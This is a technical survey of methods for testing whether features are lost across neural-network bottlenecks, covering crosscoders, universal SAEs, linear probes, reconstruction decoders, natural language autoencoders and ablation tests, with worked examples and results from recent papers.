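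Reserved latents may help a researcher find examples of lost features, but they cannot show how many features were lost, because the researcher chooses the number of reserved latents before training. In one of the paper's main experiments, 5% of the dictionary was reserved for each model. With that setting, 5% of the latents would be labelled before-only even if the bottleneck lost nothing.

Without reserved latents, a crosscoder's most one-sided latents may not form a distinct group. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared an ordinary crosscoder with one that has reserved latents, using 8,192 latents in each. The nearest neighbours of a reserved latent belonged to its own group 98.4% of the time. The figure was 15.8% for the 819 latents in the ordinary crosscoder that leaned most towards the same model. Part of this gap probably comes from the zeros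 built into the reserved design.

### Reconstruction and scale

A before-only latent contributes almost nothing to ŷ. If ŷ is a poor reconstruction of y, this is weak evidence that the bottleneck removed the feature, because the feature may be in the part of y that the crosscoder missed. The crosscoder is less likely to have missed the feature if it reconstructs y as well as it reconstructs x, because less of y is then unexplained.

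A shared dictionary can reconstruct one side much better than the other. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder on four language models with about a billion parameters each. It explained 68% or 69% of the variance in three of them but only 23% in Gemma 3. An SAE trained on Gemma 3 alone explained 87%, so the low figure was due to the crosscoder. If Gemma 3's activations had been the ones after a bottleneck, many features would have seemed lost only because the crosscoder had not learned to reconstruct them there.

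The score for each side should therefore be close to that of an SAE trained on that side alone. Even a close score leaves some doubt about individual features. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model and 87.0% in the chat model, and the unexplained eighth or so of each could contain many weak features. Each before-only latent therefore still needs its own check against the reconstruction error, as in latent scaling. Good reconstruction also can't rule out the problem in the dogs and cats example, where all three dictionaries reconstructed the data perfectly.

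The relative scale of x and y matters because the loss sums their squared errors. Suppose x typically has length 100 and y has length 10. Failing to explain 1% of x's squared length then adds as much to the loss as failing to explain all of y's, so the trained dictionary may reconstruct y poorly.

Differences in scale also distort the relative decoder norm, much as they can distort the results from a frozen SAE. If a bottleneck only divides every vector by ten, each latent's decoder vector will be a tenth as long after the bottleneck as before it, so every latent will have a Δ of 0.05 and seem lost.

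Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by normalizing each layer's activations separately before training. Minder and colleagues report that the chat model's larger activation norms shifted their whole distribution of Δ towards that model. In SharedSAE, each model's encoder scores the latents, and Ognev and colleagues normalize these scores so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate the choice of latents. Removing this normalization didn't change the training loss, so a good loss does not rule out the problem.

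Normalization can also create a smaller distortion. Suppose a bottleneck removes features that account for half the variance and passes the rest unchanged. Rescaling y to match the overall size of x makes each surviving feature √2 times as strong after the bottleneck as before. Its Δ is then 0.65, just outside the range for shared latents. A researcher can allow for this by placing the cut-offs around the main peak of the Δ distribution. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets its boundaries by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the observed values. But separate peaks don't prove that the classes are real. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had three clear peaks, yet most of its chat-only latents were misclassified.

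### Encoding each side alone

In an ordinary crosscoder, x and y jointly determine which latents fire, so a latent can fire because of x even if nothing in y would have activated it. Universal SAEs remove this dependence on both inputs.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier (ViT). At each training step, they picked one model at random, computed a sparse code from its activations alone, and used that code to reconstruct the activations of all three models.

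The code computed from one model's activations explained some of the variance in the other two models' activations. For each model, between 27% and 34% of latent firings coincided with the same latent firing for both other models on the same image patch. Some latents fired only for DINOv2, including several for lines that converge in perspective, so joint training does not remove every exclusive feature.

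Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23% to 38% of the universal dictionary's latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They note that universal training favors concepts that all the models represent well, whereas training a separate SAE does not. The study did not test for lost features, because none of the three models is a compressed version of another.

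Their design could still test a bottleneck by encoding y alone and reconstructing x. In the example with dogs and cats, y is always g, so the best reconstruction of x is the average of d₁ and d₂. If dogs and cats are equally common, that average explains none of the variance in x, so the test detects the loss that the relative decoder norm did not. Encoding x and reconstructing y would not detect it, because the reconstruction would be perfect.

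The same approach gives a survival rate for individual latents. A researcher can compute each latent's activation from x alone and from y alone, then correlate the two across tokens. This works like the test with a frozen SAE, but x and y can have different widths.

Ognev and colleagues show why the separate encodings matter. They tested SPARC, an earlier method that chooses one set of active latents for all models together. Its latents' activations were highly correlated across models, but partly because all the models had to use the same latents. When SPARC instead chose latents for each model separately, it fell behind SharedSAE, and the variance it explained in Gemma 3 dropped from 63% to 25%. SharedSAE did better because it chose latents based on a single model in half of its training steps.

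### A shared encoder across an image connector

*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared dictionary across an image connector. The connector links DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna-7B, and both models stay frozen. One sparse encoder processes three kinds of activation: the original image features, the image features after the connector adapts them for the language model, and text. Each kind has its own decoder.

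To look for loss, Shen and colleagues compared how well five visual tests worked on the original and the adapted features. The original features did better on all five:

- Accuracy on spatial relations was 76.1% before adaptation and 65.5% after it.
- Accuracy on object recognition was 66.6% before and 59.8% after.
- The original features also led in counting, in locating patches and in finding images with similar content.

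The language model also did better when it had access to the original features as well as the adapted ones. When Shen and colleagues removed the original features from the module that combines the two, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 9.1% to 11.4%. Both results suggest that adaptation made some visual information harder to use, but neither shows which latents changed.

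Comparing latents is not straightforward with a shared encoder either, because the same latent could respond to different things before and after the connector. A crosscoder reconstructs both sides from one code, which ties each latent to the same tokens on both sides. SAVERA encodes the original and adapted features separately, and its alignment losses match the adapted features with text, not with the original image features. The researchers could test for a change in meaning by correlating each latent's two activations across image patches, but a low correlation might also mean that the feature was lost.

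## Probes and reconstruction as independent checks

Frozen SAEs, matched SAEs and crosscoders can all make a feature look lost when the dictionary has merely missed it. Researchers can check an apparent loss without a dictionary in two ways. They can train the same kind of linear probe on each side of the bottleneck and compare how well the probes predict a known property, or they can train a decoder to reconstruct the activation before the bottleneck from the activation after it.

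### The same probe on both sides

A linear probe gives each possible answer y a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The researcher fits A and b separately on each side of the bottleneck, using the same tokens, labels and test set. The two sides can have different widths.

Each side of the bottleneck needs its own probe, even when both sides have the same width. Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) kept probes fixed while a language model continued training. The probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from the new activations to the old ones restored the accuracy in all nine cases, so the information was still there but along different directions.

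Probes need labels, which an SAE can supply. If a latent seems to have disappeared, a researcher can label each token by whether the latent fired before the bottleneck, then train a probe to predict that label from the activation after the bottleneck. If the probe succeeds, the feature (or something that reliably accompanies it) is still linearly readable, and the second SAE or the matching rule missed it. Testing rare latents this way takes a lot of text, because a latent that fires on 0.1% of 200,000 tokens gives only 200 positive examples for training and testing together.

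Accuracy is a poor score for rare properties. If 5% of tokens have a property, a predictor that sees no activation can be right 95% of the time by always answering "no". If it instead gives "yes" a probability of 5% for every token, its average log loss is 0.286 bits per token. Suppose that probes before and after the bottleneck are both 95.5% accurate, but that the loss is 0.15 bits before it and 0.25 bits after it. Xu and colleagues define usable information as the loss without the activation minus the loss with it. In this example, usable information falls by nearly three quarters, from 0.136 bits to 0.036, while accuracy stays the same.

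The same calculation works for a single token. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this version, called pointwise V-information:

PVI = log₂ p(y | h) − log₂ p(y | no activation)

If a token has the property found in 5% of tokens and the probe gives "yes" a probability of 80% before the bottleneck, the PVI is log₂(0.8/0.05), or 4 bits. If the probability is 10% after the bottleneck, the PVI is 1 bit. PVI is negative when the activation makes the prediction worse. A researcher could use PVI to check whether a feature became harder to read on the tokens where its latent stopped firing.

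### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can fail even when the bottleneck loses no information. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The activation before the bottleneck is (a, b, ab), and the bottleneck drops the last number. The probe tests whether a and b are equal.

Before the bottleneck, a linear probe can use the last number, which is 1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ, so it gets the full bit of usable information. After the bottleneck removes that number, the linear probe with the lowest log loss ignores a and b and gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. Multiplying a by b still recovers the missing number exactly.

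A probe with a hidden layer could learn this multiplication. But a powerful enough probe may compute things that the model never computes, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model can use. Reporting results from both linear and nonlinear probes makes sense, because if only the nonlinear probe succeeds after compression, the feature is still there but has become harder to read.

In Dingeto's paper, training a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions lowered the accuracy of freshly trained linear probes but left perplexity unchanged. Dingeto concludes that the information the probes tested for was gone, but it may have remained in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't detect.

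### Probing multi-head latent attention

S and colleagues probed both sides of a learned bottleneck. Their language model has 24 layers and 114 million parameters, and its multi-head latent attention compresses each token's activation from 512 numbers to 128. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The probes used 12,800 tokens from such stories, 80% of them for training.

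The table shows accuracy at layer 12. Retention is the accuracy after compression divided by the accuracy before it.

| Property | Possible answers | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 97.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Which token it is | 32,768 | 96.5% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| Position in the text | 16 | 37.2% | 21.7% | 58.3% |
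| Next token | 32,768 | 40.1% | 19.7% | 49.2% |

A retention ratio is misleading when the accuracy before compression is low. With 16 equally common answers, guessing is right 6.25% of the time. If a probe scored 7% before the bottleneck, a compressed vector with no positional information would still have a retention of 89%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies avoids this. For the actual position probe, retention is then (21.7 − 6.25)/(37.2 − 6.25), or 50%.

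S and colleagues themselves warn about the ratio and recommend looking at absolute accuracy. But in their abstract they describe position as discarded, with "near chance accuracy", and the 21.7% accuracy is about three and a half times chance. With roughly 2,560 test tokens, sampling error is under one percentage point, so the compressed vector at layer 12 clearly has some linearly readable information about position, though less than the activation it came from.

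The perfect retention for characters has the opposite problem, because its baseline is missing. If 95% of the tokens were not characters, always answering "no" would score 95%. S and colleagues don't report the share, so the two probes may have learned the property equally well, or neither may have learned much. (The abstract gives 98% retention, although the lowest figure for any layer in the body of the paper is 99.0%.)

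Token identity shows the clearest loss, but the size of the loss varies greatly with depth. Retention was 93.5% at the first layer, 35.2% at layer 20 and 84.1% at the last layer. The probes had only about 10,000 training tokens for 32,768 possible answers, so most answers never appeared in training. They could do well only because children's stories repeat a small vocabulary.

S and colleagues think the bottleneck is larger than it needs to be. On average, 59 of the 128 singular directions of the compression matrix account for 99% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). If there was room to spare, training dropped token identity and position for some reason other than lack of room. However, energy doesn't measure how useful a direction is, only how strongly the matrix passes it, because a later matrix with large weights can still read a weak direction.

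The study covers one training run, uses only linear probes, and has no random baseline. Probing a random projection from 512 numbers to 128 would show how much accuracy drops from narrowing alone, and so how much of the drop depends on what this bottleneck learned.

### Rebuilding the original activation

A decoder tests everything in the activation at once and needs no labels. Let x be the before-activation, y the after-activation and g a decoder trained to minimise the squared error. The best possible decoder, g*, outputs the average of all the before-activations that could have produced y. Any other decoder's error splits into two parts:

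E‖x − g(y)‖² = E‖x − g*(y)‖² + E‖g*(y) − g(y)‖²

The first term on the right is the variation in x that no decoder can recover from y, which is what the bottleneck lost. The second is the error added because the trained decoder is worse than the best possible one. An experiment measures only their sum, so a low error shows that little variance was lost, but a high error may come from a bad decoder.

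Features can be lost even when the reconstruction error is low, as with an SAE's reconstruction score. If the activation's total variance is 100, a feature that adds a vector of length 1 on 1% of tokens contributes only about 0.01% of that variance, so losing it barely changes the error.

Running a frozen before-SAE on both x and g(y) would break the error down by latent. But a decoder trained on squared error learns to output the average of the inputs consistent with y. If y leaves an even chance that a feature is present, the best decoder restores it at half strength, which may be too weak to activate the latent.

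### Neighbours and patches in image connectors

Li and colleagues used both geometry and reconstruction to study the connectors of LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For the geometric test, they found each image's k nearest neighbours before and after the connector and computed the overlap:

R(x, k) = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

The neighbour lists overlapped by around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6%, and by only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. On one set of 10,000 images, random lists of 100 neighbours would overlap by about 1%.

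A point's nearest neighbour can change without any loss of information. Among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Multiplying every first coordinate by 4 moves (1, 0) to (4, 0), so the nearest neighbour becomes (0, 2). Dividing the first coordinates by 4 recovers the original points.

In the bird-photograph test, Qwen2.5-VL's connector made searches for the same species more accurate, although the neighbour overlap was only 8%. Idefics2 had an overlap of 39%, yet the share of searches with the right species among the five nearest images fell from 30.8% to 25.3%. A low overlap shows that the connector rearranged the images, which may be an improvement.

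For the reconstruction test, Li and colleagues trained a decoder for each model to rebuild the vision encoder's vector for every image patch. Each decoder had more parameters than the connector. They compared the reconstruction loss with caption quality, measured by CIDEr, which scores a caption by its overlap with human ones. The last column shows the correlation between loss and caption score across the images for each model.

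| Model | Decoder | Loss | CIDEr | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 27M, feed-forward | 0.087 | 81.3 | −0.08 |
| Idefics2 | 844M, transformer | 0.796 | 53.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 843M, transformer | 1.069 | 13.0 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues point out that lower loss goes with better captions across the three models, but this is weak evidence because the decoders differ and Qwen2.5-VL's captions depended heavily on the prompt. When they gave LLaVA a transformer decoder and kept the connector the same, its loss on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237, so the decoder caused the whole increase.

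Qwen2.5-VL's decoder may have recovered almost nothing. Li and colleagues standardized the activations before training, so a decoder that always guessed the mean would score about 1 if the reported loss is an average over the numbers in each vector. (The paper's formula uses a sum, but values this close to 1 look like averages.) Yet the bird test shows that the connector's output contains plenty of information about the image, so a failed decoder, like a failed probe, doesn't prove that information is absent. Such a failure would also explain why this model's loss did not predict its caption quality.

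Comparing images within one model is more informative, because the connector and decoder stay the same. For Idefics2, the quarter of images with the highest loss had a CIDEr score of 40.8, compared with 66.1 for the quarter with the lowest. For LLaVA, the scores were 74.0 and 87.0. But cluttered photographs may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, so this doesn't show that the connector caused the worse captions.

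Li and colleagues also used VizWiz, which has questions about photographs taken by blind and low-vision people and marks where the answer appears in each image. For LLaVA, higher loss in the marked area was associated with lower accuracy, while higher loss elsewhere was associated with higher accuracy. General difficulty would have lowered accuracy in both cases, so this is better evidence that losing particular details leads to wrong answers. For Idefics2, higher loss in either area was associated with lower accuracy, which general difficulty could explain, so the best evidence comes from LLaVA, whose connector is not a bottleneck.

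### A bottleneck made of text

A natural language autoencoder compresses an activation into a passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

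They report the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance can't come from differences in activation length, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled every activation to length 1 beforehand.

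This score measures what the reconstructor gets from the text, which may differ from what a person would get. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor reversed the swap, the score would be unchanged. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that this holds for any consistent relabelling. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a successful round trip shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation truthfully.

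Evidence for such private codes is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data.

The score can also be high when the details are wrong. Dingeto tested a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in its explanations with false ones, one at a time. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes lowered the score noticeably. The 2% is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, most of the score seems to come from the general subject of the text.

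SAEs could show which features survive the round trip. The reconstruction ĥ lies in the same space as h, so one frozen SAE could encode both. A brief search found no study that does this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the explanations with SAE latents and found strong agreement, but they tested whether active latents supported the claims in the text. An explanation that left out most of the active latents could still do well on that test.

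### Why the text may leave something out

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked what the explanations revealed as training continued. They suggest three reasons why useful information may be missing:

- The activation may not contain it. After the first 100 training steps, explanations got no better at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
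- The activation may contain it, but including it may do little for reconstruction. Explanations became less informative about mathematical methods and a book's historical period late in training, while reconstruction kept improving.
- Including it may help reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. Explanations continued to improve at revealing a secret word for most of training.

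A probe on the activation is a more direct test than these trends, which are indirect evidence. Dingeto used one on artificial data to distinguish a storage gap (the activation lacks the information) from a readout gap (the activation has the information, but the text omits it or gets it wrong). Some properties were 55–72% decodable from the activation but were correct in the explanations only 15–26% of the time.

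Probing also casts doubt on one of Bazzani and Mossing's hypotheses, that activations may contain little information about whether a hint changed the model's answer. Denamganaï studied a similar question in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, running each model with and without the hint to see whether the hint mattered. A linear probe could read this from the activation in both models, but the written explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. The models and tasks differ, so Bazzani and Mossing may still be right about Qwen3-8B. Training a linear probe on their activations would help test this, though if it failed, the information could still be present in a nonlinear form.

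### Losses inside the SAE

An SAE also loses information, because its reconstruction is only approximate. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear map could predict about half of the SAE's error vector from the original activation, so the error is not just noise. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not fix the problem.

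A researcher can train a probe on four inputs to separate the SAE's losses from the bottleneck's. The accuracies below are made up and cover three yes-or-no properties, for which chance is 50%.

| What the probe receives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-activation | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| SAE reconstruction of the before-activation | 94% | 94% | 55% |
| After-activation | 94% | 56% | 94% |
| SAE reconstruction of the after-activation | 55% | 54% | 54% |

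Property A passed through the bottleneck, but the second SAE lost it. A linear probe could no longer read property B at the bottleneck. Property C also passed through, but neither SAE preserved it in a linearly readable form, so comparing their dictionaries would probably not show whether it survived.

Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error but preserve different features. Suppose one input contains feature A at strength 1 and another contains feature B at strength 1, along perpendicular directions. One SAE reconstructs A at half strength and B exactly, while the other does the reverse. Both use one active latent per input and have a total squared error of 0.25 over the two inputs.

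Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that equal error and sparsity leave this choice open, and adds a term to the SAE's loss to control it. "Decoder" here means a linear probe, not the SAE's own decoder. Let X be a matrix with n activations as its rows. For any list of targets y, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on large weights) makes the predictions K_X y, where

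K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

If X̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of X, the squared difference ‖K_X − K_X̂‖² measures how much compression changes the predictions of refitted probes across all possible targets. In the example with A and B, if nλ = 1, the probe's prediction for a feature at strength s is s²/(s² + 1). Halving the strength from 1 to 0.5 lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 0.2. Without the penalty, the probe could undo the halving by doubling its weight.

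Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. Adding the new term reduced the change in probe predictions by 10.6–11.4% and slightly lowered reconstruction error. The SAE with the new term did clearly better on 67–69% of random targets and clearly worse on 9–10%.

The new SAEs improved probe predictions without making single latents more informative. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new design. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the new SAEs kept its predictions on ordinary text slightly closer to the original, but accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A refitted probe can adjust to the reconstruction, whereas GPT-2's later layers have fixed weights, so a feature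 can be easier for a probe to read and still be less useful to the model.

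## Testing whether a surviving feature still does its work

The comparisons so far test whether a researcher can find a feature after the bottleneck, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a bottleneck outputs two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the next layer gives y₂ a weight of zero. Nothing later in the model depends on y₂, but a latent along y₂ can still fire on exactly the same tokens as its partner before the bottleneck, and a probe can still read it perfectly.

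*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. Linear probes could read task variables from that state, but removing the probes' directions changed the model's behaviour only slightly. Removing SAE latents did more damage, but removing the latents ranked as most important did no more damage than removing random ones. The model relied on the state, but the SAE had not isolated the parts that mattered most.

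### The intervention, step by step

To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher can remove it before the bottleneck and follow the consequences:

1. Choose tokens on which before-latent j fires. Run the model normally and record the activation h, the after-latents and the output.
2. Subtract the latent's contribution, which turns h into h − zⱼdⱼ.
3. Pass the edited vector through the bottleneck, encode the result with the after-SAE, and record how much each after-latent changed.
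4. Run the rest of the model and record how much the output changed.
5. Repeat the edit with random latents that fire about as often and contribute vectors of about the same length.

Step 2 leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Some researchers instead feed the model the SAE's reconstruction with one latent removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the baseline run must then use the full reconstruction. Otherwise every latent's score includes the reconstruction error, which is probably why the ablation test on pruned models found no difference between surviving and lost latents.

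Removing random latents in step 5 shows how much damage any edit of that size would do. Hoang and colleagues removed nine TopK SAE latents from Gemma-2-2B that were active on nearly every prompt of a task in which the model looks up a label given earlier in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random latents of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. With a ReLU SAE and a copying task, removing the chosen latents lowered accuracy to 95.7% and removing random ones lowered it to 98.3%, so about two fifths of the drop was not specific to the chosen latents.

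If the after-latents change but the output doesn't, the feature passed through the bottleneck and the model may not need it. If the output changes but the after-latents don't, the feature either reached the output by another route or passed through the bottleneck in a form that the after-SAE missed.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) carried out the first three steps without a bottleneck, in models trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov removed 120 latents from one model, one at a time, and found 52,116 changes in later latents that were large and consistent enough to count, about 1% of the pairs tested. The later latent weakened in 80% of these cases. This means it was receiving support from the removed latent, although Kendiukhov calls such links inhibitory. The counterpart of a surviving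 feature should also weaken when its source is removed.

The closest test at a true learned bottleneck is in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025), which trained an SAE on the compressed vectors of an autoencoder for 3D shapes. Subtracting one latent made the decoder draw some shapes in a different place. The subtraction tests the path from the bottleneck to the output, but not the path into the bottleneck.

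### The effect of one latent on another

For a linear bottleneck, the result of step 3 follows almost entirely from the weights. Let y = Wh, and let eₖ and bₖ be the encoder direction and bias of after-latent k. Before its activation function, the latent receives

aₖ = eₖᵀWh + bₖ

Replacing h with the before-SAE's sum of terms zⱼdⱼ, its constant and its error gives

aₖ = Σⱼ zⱼ(eₖᵀWdⱼ) + eₖᵀW(constant + error) + bₖ

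Removing latent j deletes one term of the sum, so the change is

Δaₖ = −zⱼ · eₖᵀWdⱼ

The activation zⱼ varies from token to token, but eₖᵀWdⱼ is fixed, so a researcher can compute the link between every pair of latents without running the model on any text. If the error term supplies most of aₖ, the before-dictionary doesn't explain latent k, even if some before-latent matches it well.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derived the same product without W for transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward layers. They also extended it to attention heads, where the attention weight between two tokens multiplies the effect. For multi-head latent attention, the corresponding effect of latent j on a later latent k, through the values of one head, is

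attention weight × zⱼ × eₖᵀW_out W_upV W_down dⱼ

where W_out is the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. This formula holds the attention weights fixed and ignores any normalization. Removing latent j also changes the keys, and so which tokens the model attends to, which only a real run can measure.

Activation functions complicate the link. Suppose that eₖᵀWdⱼ is 0.5 and zⱼ is 4, so that removing latent j lowers latent k's input by 2. The change in latent k's output depends on where its input started:

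| Input to latent k | Change in output, ReLU | Change in output, JumpReLU with threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 → 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 → 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 → −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 → −3 | 0 | 0 |

The same link can have no effect on one token and a larger effect than the formula predicts on another. If the link is negative, removing latent j can switch latent k on. TopK keeps only a fixed number of latents active, so removing latent j can also change an after-latent to which it has no link, by changing which latents are kept. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore applies its version of the formula only to the latents that TopK selected on the given input.

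### Jacobians for nonlinear bottlenecks

If the bottleneck is nonlinear, the Jacobian entry ∂z′ₖ/∂zⱼ replaces the fixed link. Farnik and colleagues checked how well it predicts large changes in a feed-forward layer of Pythia-410M. They subtracted 1 from the activation of a before-latent (median activation 2.5) and compared the resulting change in an after-latent with the Jacobian entry. The two nearly agreed for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Most of the nonlinear cases they describe had the shape of a JumpReLU, flat up to a threshold and straight after it.

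The 97.7% agreement may overstate how well the Jacobian predicts changes. The training penalizes large Jacobian entries, so most are close to zero, and a prediction of almost no change is easy to get right. Measuring agreement on the large entries alone would be a better test, since those are the links a study of survival would report.

The penalty makes it easier to link the two dictionaries, because each after-latent then depends strongly on only a few before-latents. But as Farnik and colleagues strengthened it, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the after-SAE. Across a bottleneck, that would look like information loss. Comparing the after-SAE with an ordinary SAE of the same size and sparsity would reveal the problem.

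They also applied the method to a transformer with random weights, where the links were much less sparse than in the trained model. The same control would work for a bottleneck. If a bottleneck with random weights produces links as sparse as the trained one's, the links come from the SAEs and not from anything the bottleneck learned.

Removing one before-latent tests whether an after-latent depends on it. *SCALAR* describes a complementary test of whether a few before-latents are enough to reproduce the after-latent's activation. For each after-latent, the test keeps only the before-latents with selected links to it, sets the others to zero, runs the model up to the second SAE and measures the after-latent's activation. If a feature survives as a single latent, keeping only the matching before-latent should reproduce most of that activation. If the feature merged with others, several before-latents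 will be necessary.

### Carrying an ablation from one SAE to another

A match between two latents suggests that removing either one should have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in November 2026 on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The SAEs in each comparison came from the same layer, with no compression, and differed only in their seeds. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li then used one-to-one assignment on decoder cosine to match each sampled latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

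Let δ be the change in the encoder's final output when Li removes a latent, and δ′ the change when Li removes its match instead. The output error, summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training, is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The error ε is 0 if the two removals have identical effects and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so a match whose removal has an effect in the right direction but half the size just passes. Unlike the similarity of effects, which is a cosine, ε also depends on differences in size.

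Li calls a match strong if both the decoder directions and the encoder directions have a cosine above 0.7. Only strong matches passed in these settings:

| Setting | Active latents per token | All pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 76 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

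At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. The SAEs at that layer were by far the densest, so the low pass rate may be due as much to the SAEs as to the layer. Chance matches can't explain the passes, because none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried replacing each latent with up to eight latents from the other SAE, but this did not raise the number of passes at layer 6. Using a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE raised it from 304 to 345.

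Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li tested two cheaper predictors. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. The layer rule compares what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the SAEs read:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the co-activation, and r is the overall size of the match's activations divided by the overall size of the first latent's. The rule predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25. Across the three settings, the cosine rule was wrong on 57 to 86 pairs and the layer rule on 23 to 34. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it also made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of latents.

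For given values of c and ρ, the layer error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². A pair can therefore pass the layer rule only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the cut-off in the pruning study, fail even if they fire identically. Two latents whose decoder cosine and co-activation are both 0.9 also fail. This fits the results at layer 6, where the layer rule was wrong on only 34 pairs. At least 174 of the 208 failing strong matches therefore already differed at layer 6, before any later layer could magnify the difference.

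Later layers sometimes magnify a layer error. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used to find that pair. At layer 6, the layer rule took 0.010 seconds per pair and the output test took 1.081 seconds, so it makes sense to screen all pairs with the rule and run the output test only on the matches that a conclusion depends on.

The layer rule applies only when both latents write into the same space, which a bottleneck prevents unless W can carry the first latent's direction across. The output test doesn't require a shared space. A researcher can remove latent j before the bottleneck, separately remove its match k after it, and compare the two changes in the output. If the changes agree, latent k does the work that latent j did. If removing j changes the output much more than removing k, some of j's effect travels through other after-latents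 or around the bottleneck.

### Comparing effects token by token

Hoang and colleagues give a reason not to summarize each latent by its average effect on the output and compare the averages, although that would be simpler. They removed the same latent in many contexts, recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, and looked for patterns in these changes, such as one or a few shared directions.

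Very few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Of the 10,632 latents that were selected for their role in recalling a city's country and had enough data, 25 did. Of the 239 latents active in copying, rule-following and similar tasks, three did. Latents in the first group more often had effects confined to a few directions (14% of latents for a ReLU SAE, 30% and 36% for two other designs), but most latents in both groups showed no simple pattern. All of these results come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

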